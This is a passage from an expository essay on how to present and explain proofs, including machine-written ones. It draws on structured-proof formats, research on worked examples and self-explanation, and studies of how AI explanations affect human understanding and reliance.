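> Let P be a finite set of primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4. Let N be four times the product of the primes in P, minus 1. The product is a positive whole number, so four times the product is at least 4, and N is at least 3. In particular, N is greater than 1. Four times a whole number is even, and subtracting 1 from an even number gives an odd number, so N is odd. By standard arguments, N has a prime factor q that leaves remainder 3. If q were in P, it would divide both N and N + 1, and therefore 1, which is impossible. So P does not contain all such primes.

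Every sentence is true, but the proof carefully explains why N is odd and greater than 1 and then gives no real argument for the only step that needs an idea.

The easiest improvement is to open the proof with an overview, so that the reader knows what the number N is for before the proof defines it. The overview could read: "Given any finite list of these primes, we build a number N that none of them divides, but that must have a prime factor of the same kind. That factor is missing from the list, so no finite list is complete."

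An overview can be wrong even when the rest of the proof is correct, because the rest doesn't depend on it. In one First Proof solution, all the technical details were correct, but a referee found the description of the strategy "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". A kernel wouldn't catch this mistake, because it doesn't check the description.

Next, the step hidden behind "standard arguments" should be stated as a named lemma. We can call it the remainder lemma: if two numbers each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so does their product. We can prove this by multiplying out.

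(4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1

N is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. If they all left remainder 1, then by the lemma N would too. But N is one less than a multiple of 4, so it leaves remainder 3. At least one of its prime factors must therefore leave remainder 3.

Once the lemma stands on its own, it is also easier to see where the method stops working. Suppose we wanted infinitely many primes that leave remainder 1 instead. The lemma would need a counterpart for remainder 3, and there isn't one, since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1. A number can leave remainder 1 without having any prime factor that does. (There are infinitely many of these primes too, but the proof needs another idea.)

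Uri Leron, a mathematics educator, proposed in the 1980s that authors arrange the whole proof in levels, from the top down. At the top level, we would write only that, for any finite list, we will construct a number with two properties: no prime on the list divides it, and at least one of its prime factors leaves remainder 3. Such a factor is a new prime of the right kind, so the list was incomplete. One level down, we define N and show that it has both properties. The proof of the remainder lemma goes at the bottom.

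In Leron's arrangement, the reader learns what the number N has to do before seeing a formula for it, and can even try to find such a number before reading on. Most written proofs instead begin with the formula, which seems to come from nowhere, and the reader finds out at the end why it was a good choice. A reader in a hurry can stop after Leron's top level and still know how the argument goes.

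The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also organizes proofs in levels, but he numbers every step. *How to Write a Proof* describes how he started out with the usual mixture of prose, formulas and lemmas, became lost in a maze of details, and then borrowed hierarchical structure from programming. With N defined as before, our proof becomes:

1. No prime on the list divides N.
   - 1.1. Every prime on the list divides N + 1.
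   - 1.2. A prime that divided both N and N + 1 would divide 1, which no prime does.
2. Some prime factor of N leaves remainder 3.
   - 2.1. N is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3.
   - 2.2. If they all left remainder 1, N would too, by the remainder lemma.
   - 2.3. N leaves remainder 3, because N + 1 is a multiple of 4.
3. The list is missing a prime that leaves remainder 3, by steps 1 and 2.

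In *How to write a 21st century proof*, Lamport says the purpose of this format is to make it harder to prove things that are not true. It should do that well, because "by standard arguments" would have to appear here as a step 2 with nothing underneath, where anyone can see the gap. But a list like this presents all its steps alike. Step 2.2 contains the idea and step 2.1 is bookkeeping, but the numbering doesn't show the difference. This is another form of the smoothness that Tao complains about.

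The levels do help with a problem every proof author has, which is how much detail to include. Ayala-Rincón and Silva, in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*, point out that too little detail leaves readers to fill the gaps, while too much can hide the big picture. On a screen, readers can open only the steps they need explained. *A Structured Proof Format* presents a layout for browsing proofs this way, with a school problem (proving that k³ + k is always even) as its example. The compact and readable editions of the Riemann proof, by contrast, each have one fixed level of detail.

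Levels and numbers still leave the argument abstract. A generic example is a particular case, worked through using steps that would work for any other case. For the list 3, 7, 11, the product is 231, four times that is 924, and N is 923. None of the three primes divides 923, because they all divide 924. And 923 leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, so its prime factors can't all leave remainder 1. We factor 923 only after this reasoning, and get 13 × 71. 13 leaves remainder 1, while 71 leaves remainder 3 and wasn't on the list.

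If we had factored 923 straight away, 71 would have looked like a lucky find, and the reader would have learned nothing about the next list. This example also corrects the common misunderstanding that N itself has to be prime. The shorter list 3, 7 would not have corrected it, because it gives 83, which is prime.

We still haven't explained how anyone would think of multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1. We need a motivated account, which shows how a person could have found each step. The obvious starting point is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes (Proposition 9.20 in the *Elements*). In its modern form, it multiplies the primes on a list, adds 1 and takes a prime factor of the result. If we try this with 3, 7 and 11, we get 232, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 29. The 29 is new, but it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so it isn't the kind of prime we need.

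The new number needs a factor that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Multiplying numbers with remainder 1 always gives remainder 1, so the new number will have such a factor if it leaves remainder 3 itself. It also has to be one away from a multiple of 231, so that none of the old primes divides it. We multiply 231 by 4 to get a number with remainder 0, then subtract 1 to get remainder 3.

A reader who has followed this proof can adapt it by replacing 4 with 6 to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 5 when divided by 6.

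The motivated account is the longest of these versions, and it includes a failed attempt that a tidy proof would leave out. It doesn't have to describe how the proof was really found, as long as a person *could* have found it that way. Tao would like authors to describe their insights and false starts, but he finds current AI tools, especially proprietary ones, opaque about how they solve problems. Someone who wants to motivate an AI proof may therefore have to work out a plausible route afterwards.

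### Testing the remedies

Sensible ideas for explaining proofs, like these, can disappoint when people test them. Lara Alcock and Nicola Wilkinson produced "e-Proofs", videos in which visual annotations link each statement of a proof to the statements it follows from. Students liked them, but *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) reports that they didn't lead to measured improvements in comprehension. One possible reason is that viewers could watch the links appear without having to work out any of them.

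Kambhamettu and colleagues built a system that lets readers interact with a proof. It starts with an ordinary written proof and has an AI model produce a matching proof in Lean, with the steps in the same order. A second model links each written step to the corresponding code. When the reader picks a number, the system runs the Lean proof on it and fills in the values at every step. The reader can also click a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

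One of their examples is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. The proof factors x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1). A reader who wonders why x must be greater than 2 can move a slider to x = 2, where x² − 1 is 3, a prime. The factors are then 1 and 3, and a factor of 1 doesn't prevent a number from being prime. The system flags the steps that fail, so the reader can see why the condition is needed.

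To test it, the researchers recruited 16 computer science undergraduates. Each studied one pair of theorems with the new system and another pair with a plain written proof and the Gemini chatbot, for 15 minutes each. The chatbot came with suggested prompts, including requests for worked examples. Afterwards, without access to either tool, the students described the proofs in their own words, answered questions about them and put scrambled proof steps back in order.

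An instructor who didn't know which tool the students had used compared their descriptions two at a time. The instructor preferred the ones written after using the explorable version in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. On the remaining comprehension questions, students averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the explorable version and 1.67 with the chatbot.

The difference between the descriptions may be partly stylistic. One theorem was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The trick is to multiply the outer two factors and the inner two, which gives products that differ by 2. Kambhamettu and colleagues print two descriptions of this proof. Both contain the trick, but the one by a student who had used their system includes the formulas, and the instructor preferred it for its precision. It's hard to tell from this comparison which student understood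 the proof better.

Their other example is more convincing. Students were asked how the theorem could be generalized. A student who had used the explorable version saw that the four numbers could be spaced differently if the constant at the end changed to match. A student who had used the chatbot kept the + 1, which is wrong. For numbers two apart, the constant has to be 16, as in 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121 = 11². Both students had the median score for the tool they had used, so they weren't hand-picked extremes.

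Students did no better at putting scrambled proofs in order after using the explorable version than after using the chatbot. They put 59% of the steps in the right position after the explorable version and 64% after the chatbot, a difference well within chance. But with either tool, they correctly ordered more than 90% of pairs of steps relative to each other, which left little room for improvement.

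It isn't clear which feature made the difference. On average, students tried about 11 examples with the explorable version and asked the chatbot roughly three questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that being able to try things out quickly may have mattered more than the underlying Lean proof, although they think the Lean proof made that speed possible. The novelty of the interface may have helped too. Because everyone in the comparison group had a chatbot, we can't tell how either tool compares with reading the proof unaided. The study didn't test what students remembered later or whether they could use the ideas on new problems.

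For now, the system works only on short proofs about numbers, where the algebra is simple and each step follows from earlier ones. It can fail even on these. In a proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for odd n, the written version factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean version substituted 2k + 1 for n, so the steps no longer matched. The system still can't handle Dirichlet's theorem (1837), which extends our result about remainder 3 to every case where it could hold.

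## What does research on worked examples say about presenting solutions?

For forty years, psychologists have tested how best to present solutions to school problems, but hardly anyone has tested how best to present machine-written proofs. Much of the psychologists' research concerns the *worked example*, a problem shown with its full solution for the learner to study instead of solve.

The best-known early experiments are from 1985, when the psychologist John Sweller and his colleague Graham Cooper taught algebra to students in their ninth year of school. A typical problem was to rearrange a = ag + b so that a stands alone:

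a − ag = b

a(1 − g) = b

a = b/(1 − g)

All the students first saw a few worked examples. One group then received pairs of similar problems, with the first in each pair already solved and the second left for them to solve. The other group had to solve all of the same problems. Both groups then took the same test without any examples.

In the experiments reported in *The Use of Worked Examples*, two groups studied for the same amount of time, but the group that studied examples solved only half as many problems. According to Matuschak's notes on the paper, this group still took roughly half as long as the other on test problems similar to the ones they had practised, and made about a fifth as many errors.

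The advantage vanished on problems that differed even modestly from the practised ones. This matters here because understanding an idea includes being able to use it on a new problem. Suppose the test had asked students to solve a + b = ag for a. They would have needed to know how to collect the terms containing a and factor it out, and knowing only where the letters end up would not have been enough.

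Two years later, Cooper and Sweller gave students more time to learn, and this time those who studied examples also did better on unfamiliar problems. Cooper and Sweller concluded that students need to practise the basic moves until they no longer have to think about them, and that studying examples gets them to that point sooner.

### Why searching can get in the way of learning

Solving fewer problems can make people better at solving them. Sweller (2016), in *Story of a Research Program*, traces his explanation for this to an earlier experiment with number puzzles. Undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. For instance, they could get from 15 to 19 by going through 45, 16 and 48. Alternating the two moves, starting with multiplication, solved every puzzle.

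The students solved nearly all the puzzles, but very few noticed the recipe. Sweller points out that he could have taught it to them in a sentence.

Sweller concluded that the students had been too busy searching for the answer to learn how to solve the problem. People who don't know a method usually compare where they are with where they want to be, choose a move that narrows the gap, and compare again. They have to do this in working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning* (Aditomo, 2009) summarizes a version of the theory in which working memory holds about five new items for a few seconds. Sweller calls the demand on working memory *cognitive load*. If the search fills working memory, a student can reach the answer without remembering anything useful about how they got there.

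A simpler explanation for the number puzzle results is that nobody had asked the students to look for a rule. Sweller's next experiments don't fully rule this out. He and Marvin Levine found that people learned more from puzzles when they had no specific goal, and his group later found the same in geometry when students had to find as many angles as they could instead of one named angle. This fits the theory, since students without a goal don't have to keep checking how far they are from it. But students who are told to explore may also notice more.

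The benefit of worked examples has held up, whatever its exact mechanism. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) screened 8,033 abstracts and combined 55 studies, from primary school to university. On average, worked examples raised mathematics performance by 0.48 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, an average student who studied examples does better than about 68% of the comparison group. The benefit was similar whether students were meeting a topic for the first time or practising it. Learning and the Brain, a blog on research for teachers, cautions that the studies' results were not all consistent.

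### Layout can cancel the benefit

Sweller's group expected worked examples in geometry and physics to work as well as those in algebra. They found no difference between studying those examples and solving the problems, and took several years to work out why.

In algebra, each line of a solution follows from the line above, but a geometry textbook usually prints a diagram and puts the argument underneath. A reader who comes to "angle ABC" has to remember the sentence while finding the angle in the diagram, because neither makes sense alone. This search takes up working memory that the example was supposed to free.

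*Learning from Examples*, a review by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), describes how Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller tested worked examples using problems about circles. With the usual layout, students who studied examples were no more accurate than students who solved every problem, and they were slower on the test. When the researchers wrote each statement on the diagram, next to the angle it described, the students who studied examples did better than those who solved every problem.

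This problem is much worse for anyone reading the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the argument is spread over many files that depend on one another. The restated assumptions in the readable edition presumably save readers some switching between files. An AI-written proof that cites "Lemma 4.7" could do the same by repeating in half a sentence what the lemma establishes.

Reading the argument aloud is another way to let people keep their eyes on the diagram. In experiments from 1995, students who heard the statements while looking at a geometry diagram solved later problems faster than students who had to read them, though Aditomo points out that they didn't get more of them right. With a crowded diagram, even the gain in speed disappeared unless the relevant part flashed as the voice mentioned it. Sweller reports that the effect reverses with long, complicated text, because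 listeners can't go back to a sentence they missed. This is one reason to be cautious about narrated AI explanations of long proofs.

Grouping the steps also helps. Richard Catrambone and Keith Holyoak taught college students about the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of a given number of rare events. Everyone studied the same four examples, but one group's copies marked the *subgoals*, the smaller aims that each batch of steps served. That group did better on only one of four novel test problems, but Catrambone found benefits in a series of later studies.

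The wording of the labels on groups of steps hardly mattered, and leaving a gap between the groups worked as well. Catrambone suggests that seeing steps grouped together makes learners wonder what the steps have in common. If that is right, breaking a long proof into named lemmas could help readers even when the names are uninformative, as long as the breaks come in sensible places.

One example is rarely enough. Stephen Reed and Cheri Bolstad gave students problems about two workers with different speeds, where the work each does (speed times hours) has to add up to the whole job. Students saw a simple example, a harder one in which they first had to work out one of the quantities, or both, and some also saw written instructions. Those who saw both examples did best on the test, ahead of those who had one example plus the instructions.

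The examples should also vary so that students can't choose a method from a problem's story alone. Jill Quilici and Richard Mayer taught students to choose between statistical tests. In one version, every problem for a given test had a similar story, so students could learn to match the story to the test. In the other version, the stories varied within each test and recurred across tests, so they gave no clue about which test to use. Students who had studied the second version chose the right test more often.

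### Explaining the steps to oneself

A reader can look at every line of an example and still not understand it. Michelene Chi and her colleagues wanted to know what students who do understand examples are doing as they read, so they had students study a physics text, talk aloud while reading its worked examples, and then solve problems.

Chi and Bassok (1988), in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, chose mechanics because its questions often leave out important elements. One problem involves a block held on a slope by a string. The question mentions the block, the slope and the string, but the solver has to add gravity and the push of the slope against the block. Asked for the mass of the block, one weaker student started from F = ma and tried to rearrange it for m. The formula is correct, but F has to be the total of all the forces, and the student hadn't looked for them.

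A *self-explanation* is a reader's own account of why a step in a solution follows and what it is for. For example, a textbook solution might list the forces on a block and then set their sum to zero, and the reader might explain that the sum is zero because the block is at rest.

The students who later solved more problems had explained more while reading, and had explained better by tying steps to principles from the text. According to *Self-explanations* (1989), their explanations "refine and expand the conditions" for the steps in a solution, which roughly means they worked out when a step applies. They were also better at noticing when they hadn't understood something, and noticing usually led them to explain it. Weaker students mostly went back to the examples to find one they could copy.

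The 1989 study was tiny, with only eight students according to Matuschak's notes on the paper. It also couldn't show that explaining *caused* the better results, because the researchers grouped the students by how well they did afterwards. Students who already knew more physics would probably both explain more and score higher.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues combined 69 results from studies comparing students who were asked to explain with students who were not. Asking students to explain had an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. This finding has made prompts such as "Why does this step follow?" popular with lesson designers.

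But the meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues found that mathematics examples with self-explanation prompts helped less than examples without them. They conclude that adding prompts "may not be a fruitful design modification".

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a German summary for teachers, breaks down the results of Bisra and colleagues by task. Prompts improved learning by 0.79 standard deviations for students reading ordinary text, but by only 0.36 for students studying worked examples. A worked example already spells out much of what a text leaves to the reader, so it makes sense that prompts add less. Barbieri and colleagues also compared results across different studies, and the studies that used prompts may have differed from the others in other ways.

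Individual experiments give further reason to doubt that self-explanation prompts help. Aditomo's review covers three in which researchers added these prompts to mathematics examples. Two found no benefit. In the third, on probability, university students who got the prompts did worse than those who didn't.

The type of question may matter too. In Clearing House Unterricht's breakdown, the average effect was 0.42 for prompts that asked learners to justify something and 0.87 for prompts that asked them to conceptualize, or work out what an idea means. The difference is suggestive because justifying a step is close to checking it, but these averages also come from different studies with different materials.

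The better students in Chi's study explained steps to themselves when they noticed a gap in their own understanding. Students who are prompted after every line have to explain even when they have no gap, and answering also takes up working memory. On this evidence, someone presenting an AI-written proof would do better to ask one good question at the hardest step than one after each line.

### Taking steps away

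Writers can get readers to think by leaving something out, as well as by asking a question. Atkinson and colleagues print an example about finding the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white one from a box of three red balls and two white ones, without putting the first ball back.

1. Three of the five balls are red, so the chance of red first is 3/5.
2. Two of the remaining four are white, so the chance of white second is 2/4.
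3. The chance of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

The next example could have different numbers and leave out step 3. The one after that could leave out steps 2 and 3, and in the fourth the student would solve the whole problem. This is called *fading*. The student never has to search for a solution from scratch, but can't just skim the examples either.

In the early experiments, students in the comparison groups usually had to solve problems without help, so worked examples may have looked good only because the alternative was bad teaching. In *The worked-example effect* (2009), Schwonke and colleagues used a tougher comparison. They took a tutoring program that already supports students as they solve problems and added faded examples to one version. Students who used that version ended up with about the same skill and understanding as the others but needed less time. In a second experiment, students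 with faded examples also learned more efficiently.

Something similar works for programming. In a ten-lesson introductory course, Jeroen van Merriënboer had one group of students design and write programs from scratch while another group modified and extended existing ones. The second group was better at writing new programs afterwards.

Barbieri and colleagues found that correct examples alone worked better than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. An incorrect example shows a mistake and asks students to identify it, in the hope that they will then avoid it themselves. For the algebra problem, it might go from a = ag + b to a − g = b, subtracting g instead of ag.

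Not all of the individual trials are strong. One of the included trials gave algebra problems to eighth-graders, and so many students dropped out that the US government's What Works Clearinghouse accepts its results on correct examples only "with reservations" (review of *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra*, 2026). The reviewed analysis covers 81 students.

An incorrect example also has to be labeled as incorrect. When AI systems misquoted a theorem at the crucial step in the First Proof trials, readers had no warning, and a student would most likely have learned the error.

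### When help becomes a hindrance

As people get better at something, worked examples stop helping them and can slow them down. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. The usual explanation is that experts already have the method in memory, so when they are given a full solution, they have to read what they already know and match it against their own version.

Bokosmaty, Sweller and Kalyuga (2015), in *Learning geometry problem solving by studying worked examples*, compared three kinds of material. Some students solved problems without guidance. Some saw the steps of the solution, such as "this angle is also 70°". Others saw the steps and the theorem behind each one, such as that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Students who had not yet mastered the theorems learned most when the theorems were included, while students who already knew them learned most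 from the steps alone.

In another study, Paul Ayres broke algebra solutions into single steps and showed them to students one at a time. In one experiment, this led students who already knew the material to make more errors, and it didn't help beginners.

This gives some support to the First Proof referees who lost the train of thought in a pedantic solution, since detail that a student needs may make a proof harder for a specialist to follow.

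But a specialist is not an expert in every part of a proof. Jack Thorne knew some of the main tools in the Riemann proof well, though the way it combines them was new to him too. Even the best-prepared reader is something of a beginner on that part and would want a full explanation. But both Tao and the referees found that AI-written proofs tend to explain the routine parts at length and the new ones briefly.

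### The case for trying first

Some researchers think students should struggle with a problem before they see the solution. In *productive failure*, an approach associated with learning scientist Manu Kapur, students attempt a problem they haven't been taught to solve. Most fail, and then a teacher explains the method. Koedinger, another learning researcher, cites Kapur's work in arguing that struggle and confusion often improve learning in the long run. He warns that teachers can be misled if they judge learning by whether students look happy.

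This seems to contradict Sweller, who wrote in 2016 that he had once tried to convince colleagues that learning by solving problems was a dead end. In 2006, he and two co-authors went further and argued that teaching with little guidance leads to poorer learning in all cases. Aditomo reviewed eleven studies of mathematics learning from Sweller's school and found little support for a claim that strong. Nearly all the interventions were short, single sessions. The tests usually followed immediately, in the same room and format, with problems similar to the practised ones. Such tests would miss a benefit that appears only after weeks or only on unfamiliar problems.

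The two sides are also partly discussing different situations. In Sweller's number puzzles, students struggled and nobody explained the rule to them afterwards. In productive failure, students always get an explanation, and the question is only whether it should come before or after they try the problem.

For short problems with a fixed method, such as rearranging an equation, the explanation should probably come first, because students don't discover much by trying and failing. In experiments that compare the two orders, students who studied an example and then solved a problem have done better on tests than students who tried the problem first.

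The chessboard puzzle is different because trying it first can help people understand the proof. Suppose someone tries to cover the cut board by hand and places 30 dominoes. The two squares left over never touch, and on a coloured board it's easy to see that both are always black. A person who has been stuck like this a few times knows what the colouring argument explains, and may even find it alone. Someone who reads the proof first gets the explanation before they have thought much about what needs explaining.

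So trying a problem before seeing the solution is most likely to help when a failed attempt reveals something about the problem and a good explanation follows. The reader also needs to know enough to make a sensible attempt. For an AI-written proof, this suggests stating the problem and the obvious approach, then letting the reader see where that approach gets stuck before giving the new idea. The motivated account of the primes proof, in which adding 1 produced the wrong kind of prime, already follows this order.

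### One solution for two readers

Suppose we ask a language model to prove that at any party, at least two people shook hands with the same number of others. It might well answer like this:

> Let P be the set of people, with |P| = n ≥ 2, and for each p in P let d(p) be the number of people with whom p shook hands. Handshaking is symmetric and irreflexive, so 0 ≤ d(p) ≤ n − 1. Suppose d is injective. Since P and {0, 1, …, n − 1} both have n elements, d is a bijection, so there exist u and w with d(u) = 0 and d(w) = n − 1. But then w shook hands with u, so d(u) ≥ 1, a contradiction.

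The proof is correct and quite short. A beginner will get stuck on the vocabulary ("injective" just means that no two people have the same number), while a mathematician has to read to the end to find the one idea. Here is a version for the beginner:

> Five people are at a party. Show that two of them shook hands with the same number of people.
>
> *List the possible numbers.* Nobody shakes their own hand, so each person's number is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. That is five numbers for five people, so they could still all be different.
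>
> *Find two numbers that can't both occur.* If someone has a 4, they shook hands with everyone else. Everyone else then has at least 1, so nobody has a 0.
>
> *Count again.* At most four different numbers can occur among the five people, so two of them must have the same number.
>
> *Now try six people.* The possible numbers are 0 to 5. Which two can't both occur, and what follows?

The headings mark the subgoals. The symbols are gone, so readers don't have to look back to see what d(p) meant. The last part is a faded example, which gives the first step and leaves the important one to the reader. It serves the same purpose as a self-explanation prompt without interrupting the argument.

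A second problem should look different but need the same idea. For example, if several computers are joined by cables, with at most one cable between any two, must two of them have the same number of cables? They must, for the same reason. A third problem should look the same but have a different answer. If several people write letters to some of the others, must two of them have written to the same number of people? No, because with three people, Ann can write to nobody, Ben to one person and Cara to both of the others. The answer differs because Cara can write to Ann without Ann writing back, whereas a handshake always counts for both people.

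A mathematician needs only this:

> In a graph on n ≥ 2 vertices, the degrees 0 and n − 1 can't both occur, so by the pigeonhole principle two vertices have the same degree. This fails for out-degrees in a directed graph.

(The vertices are the people, and a person's degree is the number of others they shook hands with. The pigeonhole principle says that if there are more people than possible numbers, at least two people must have the same number.) An expert learns from the eight words of the second sentence what a beginner learns from the letters.

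A language model can produce both versions in seconds, which is an advantage over a textbook, but it needs information about the reader to choose the right one. Each feature of the beginner's version has some experimental support, but the features may not work well together. Tests of the combination would have to include problems like the one about letters.

### From school problems to research

Most of this evidence comes from students working on short problems, often for less than an hour. One exception is a 1987 Chinese study, in which students who learned from examples and problems instead of ordinary lessons finished a three-year mathematics course in two years. Sweller's group has also found benefits outside mathematics, such as in teaching people to recognize a designer's style. But a 700-page proof is very different from the material in these studies, and we can't infer from experiments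 on short problems how a number theorist should spend six months reading one.

Students also differ from researchers in what they want. A student needs a method for solving more problems of the same type, while someone reading a new proof often wants to know whether the idea works on other types of problems. The 1985 experiments found no benefit from worked examples for that kind of transfer.

The most important difference is that the person who writes a worked example for a school lesson already understands the solution. They know which step students find hard, where one subgoal ends and the next begins, and what they can safely leave out. With a machine-written proof, there may be nobody who knows these things yet. For example, a careful teacher working from the first version of the Riemann proof could have prepared an example on Vandiver's conjecture, which the proof turned out not to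 need.

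## How can we tell whether an explanation worked?

A teacher who has written a worked example can test the class to find out whether it helped. Nobody seems to have tested the people who read the guides to the Riemann proof. People are often wrong about whether they have understood something, so asking these readers would be easier than testing them but less reliable.

### What readers think they understand

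In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things, such as how a zipper or a can opener works. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, people's ratings fell once they had tried to explain how the things worked.

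Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It is larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who doesn't know a country's capital notices as soon as they try to name it, but most people have never had a reason to explain how a zipper works, so they haven't found out whether they can.

An explanation doesn't necessarily remove the illusion of understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* says learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, partly because they assume that knowing what happens means knowing why. Readers of the Riemann guides could easily make this mistake. The picture of zeros as waves is satisfying and easy to follow, but it covers only half of the proof, and the difficulty was always in the other half.

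AI may make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people confuse what they know with what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, though this is a conjecture about the future.

### When explanations make people agree with mistakes

Another common way to judge an explanation is to see whether people accept the answer it supports. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed what is wrong with this method in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering reasoning questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone.

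Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a highlighted phrase or sentence that supported the answer. For the law school questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences. The AI got about a third of those questions wrong, so one of the researchers had to write plausible arguments for wrong answers as well.

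On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made hardly any difference overall because they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with the law school questions.

The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer made people somewhat more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, so participants may have learned to trust it less.

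Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether an explanation worked. On the law school questions, 63% of those who got the most elaborate explanations said the AI had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

Explanations can also reduce blind trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people decide whether to trust an AI by weighing the effort of checking its answer against the benefit. When a task was hard to do alone, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. A bonus for doing the task properly also made people more careful.

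Suppose an AI system tells us which exit of a large maze we can reach from the entrance. If it also draws the route, we can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. A highlighted phrase in a beer review doesn't save us from reading the whole review, because the reviewer may change their mind in the last sentence.

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the study with Bansal, generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

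This seems largely right as an account of when people should accept an answer. But it would imply that every explanation of the Riemann proof is useless, since several kernels have already verified the proof and no reader will check it better than they did. Someone who traces the route through the maze knows that the exit is correct but is no better at solving the next maze. To find out whether they have learned anything, we have to give them a new maze to solve.

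### Questions that test understanding

A test can ask people to explain a result, say why each main part is needed, or use its ideas on a new problem. Take the proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, where N is four times the product of the primes on a list, minus 1. We could ask:

> Which facts about the numbers on the list does the proof use?

The proof uses only that the starting numbers are whole numbers greater than 1. They don't have to leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, or even be prime. Starting from 6 and 10, for example, gives 239, a prime that does leave remainder 3. A reader can check every line of the proof and still miss this, because checking a line doesn't require asking which assumptions the proof needs.

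With AI systems, researchers often ask people to predict what the system will do when its input changes. If an explanation helps people do this, they say that it improves *simulatability*. A question about the beer reviews might be:

> The system called this review positive and highlighted "crisp and refreshing". If we delete those words, what will it say?

We can easily mark this kind of question by running the system. But it tests whether people understand the system's behaviour, not whether they know when to believe it. Bansal and colleagues warn that judging explanations by how well people guess a model's output can mislead us about which ones help people make good decisions. For a proof, the closest equivalent is to change an assumption and ask which step fails, as students could do with the slider in the explorable proofs.

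We can also plant an error and see whether people find it. Here is an argument that infinitely many primes leave remainder 7 when divided by 8, with one wrong step:

> Take any finite list of such primes, and let N be eight times their product, minus 1. None of the primes on the list divides N. N leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8. A product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so N must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 7. That factor is not on the list.

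The wrong step is the claim about the prime factor. On division by 8, an odd prime can leave remainder 1, 3, 5 or 7, and 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 7. If the list contains only 7, then N is 55, which is 5 × 11, and neither factor leaves remainder 7. The theorem itself is true, so readers can't find the error by doubting the conclusion. They have to know why the original proof worked for 4. (It helps to give some readers a correct proof and not tell anyone which kind they have, because people read differently when they know there is a mistake.)

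To test transfer, we need a question that looks different from the original. After the colouring proof about dominoes, we might ask:

> If one corner square is removed from a chessboard, can 21 straight tiles, each three squares long, cover the remaining 63 squares?

Two colours don't settle whether the tiles can cover this board, so we use three. We number the rows and columns from 1 to 8, with the missing corner at (1, 1), and colour each square by the remainder when the sum of its two numbers is divided by 3. Every tile then covers one square of each colour. The tiles can't cover the board, because 22 squares have a sum divisible by 3 and 21 tiles can cover only 21 of them. Someone who understood why the colours helped has a good chance of thinking to add a third, while someone who remembers only "black and white" will get stuck.

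A test right after the explanation partly measures what people still have in mind from reading it, so we can ask any of these questions a week later and have people answer without AI help. For example, we could ask them to reconstruct the domino proof on a blank sheet of paper.

It also helps to test people before an explanation, since otherwise we may credit it with what they already knew. The rise in a person's score from before the explanation to after it is the *learner gain*. *StudentBench* (2026) measured gains on questions from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and found them equivalent for students with AI tutors and students with human ones. All participants, including those with no tutor, spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes on the first test, so comparing the groups doesn't credit tutors with what students can learn from that review alone.

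Most of these tests require whoever writes the questions to know the answers, which is a problem for a proof that nobody understands yet. A proof assistant can help with some of them. If we delete an assumption from a Lean proof and it still compiles, the proof didn't need that assumption. If we plant a false step, Lean's kernel will reject it. But writing a good transfer question still requires a person or an AI system that has found the idea behind the proof.

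### Better practice, worse exams

An experiment at a Turkish high school shows how much the choice of test can matter. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand students into three groups for a series of 90-minute mathematics sessions (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). One group practised without AI. Another used a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give away answers. A third used a version instructed to give hints and let students find the answers themselves.

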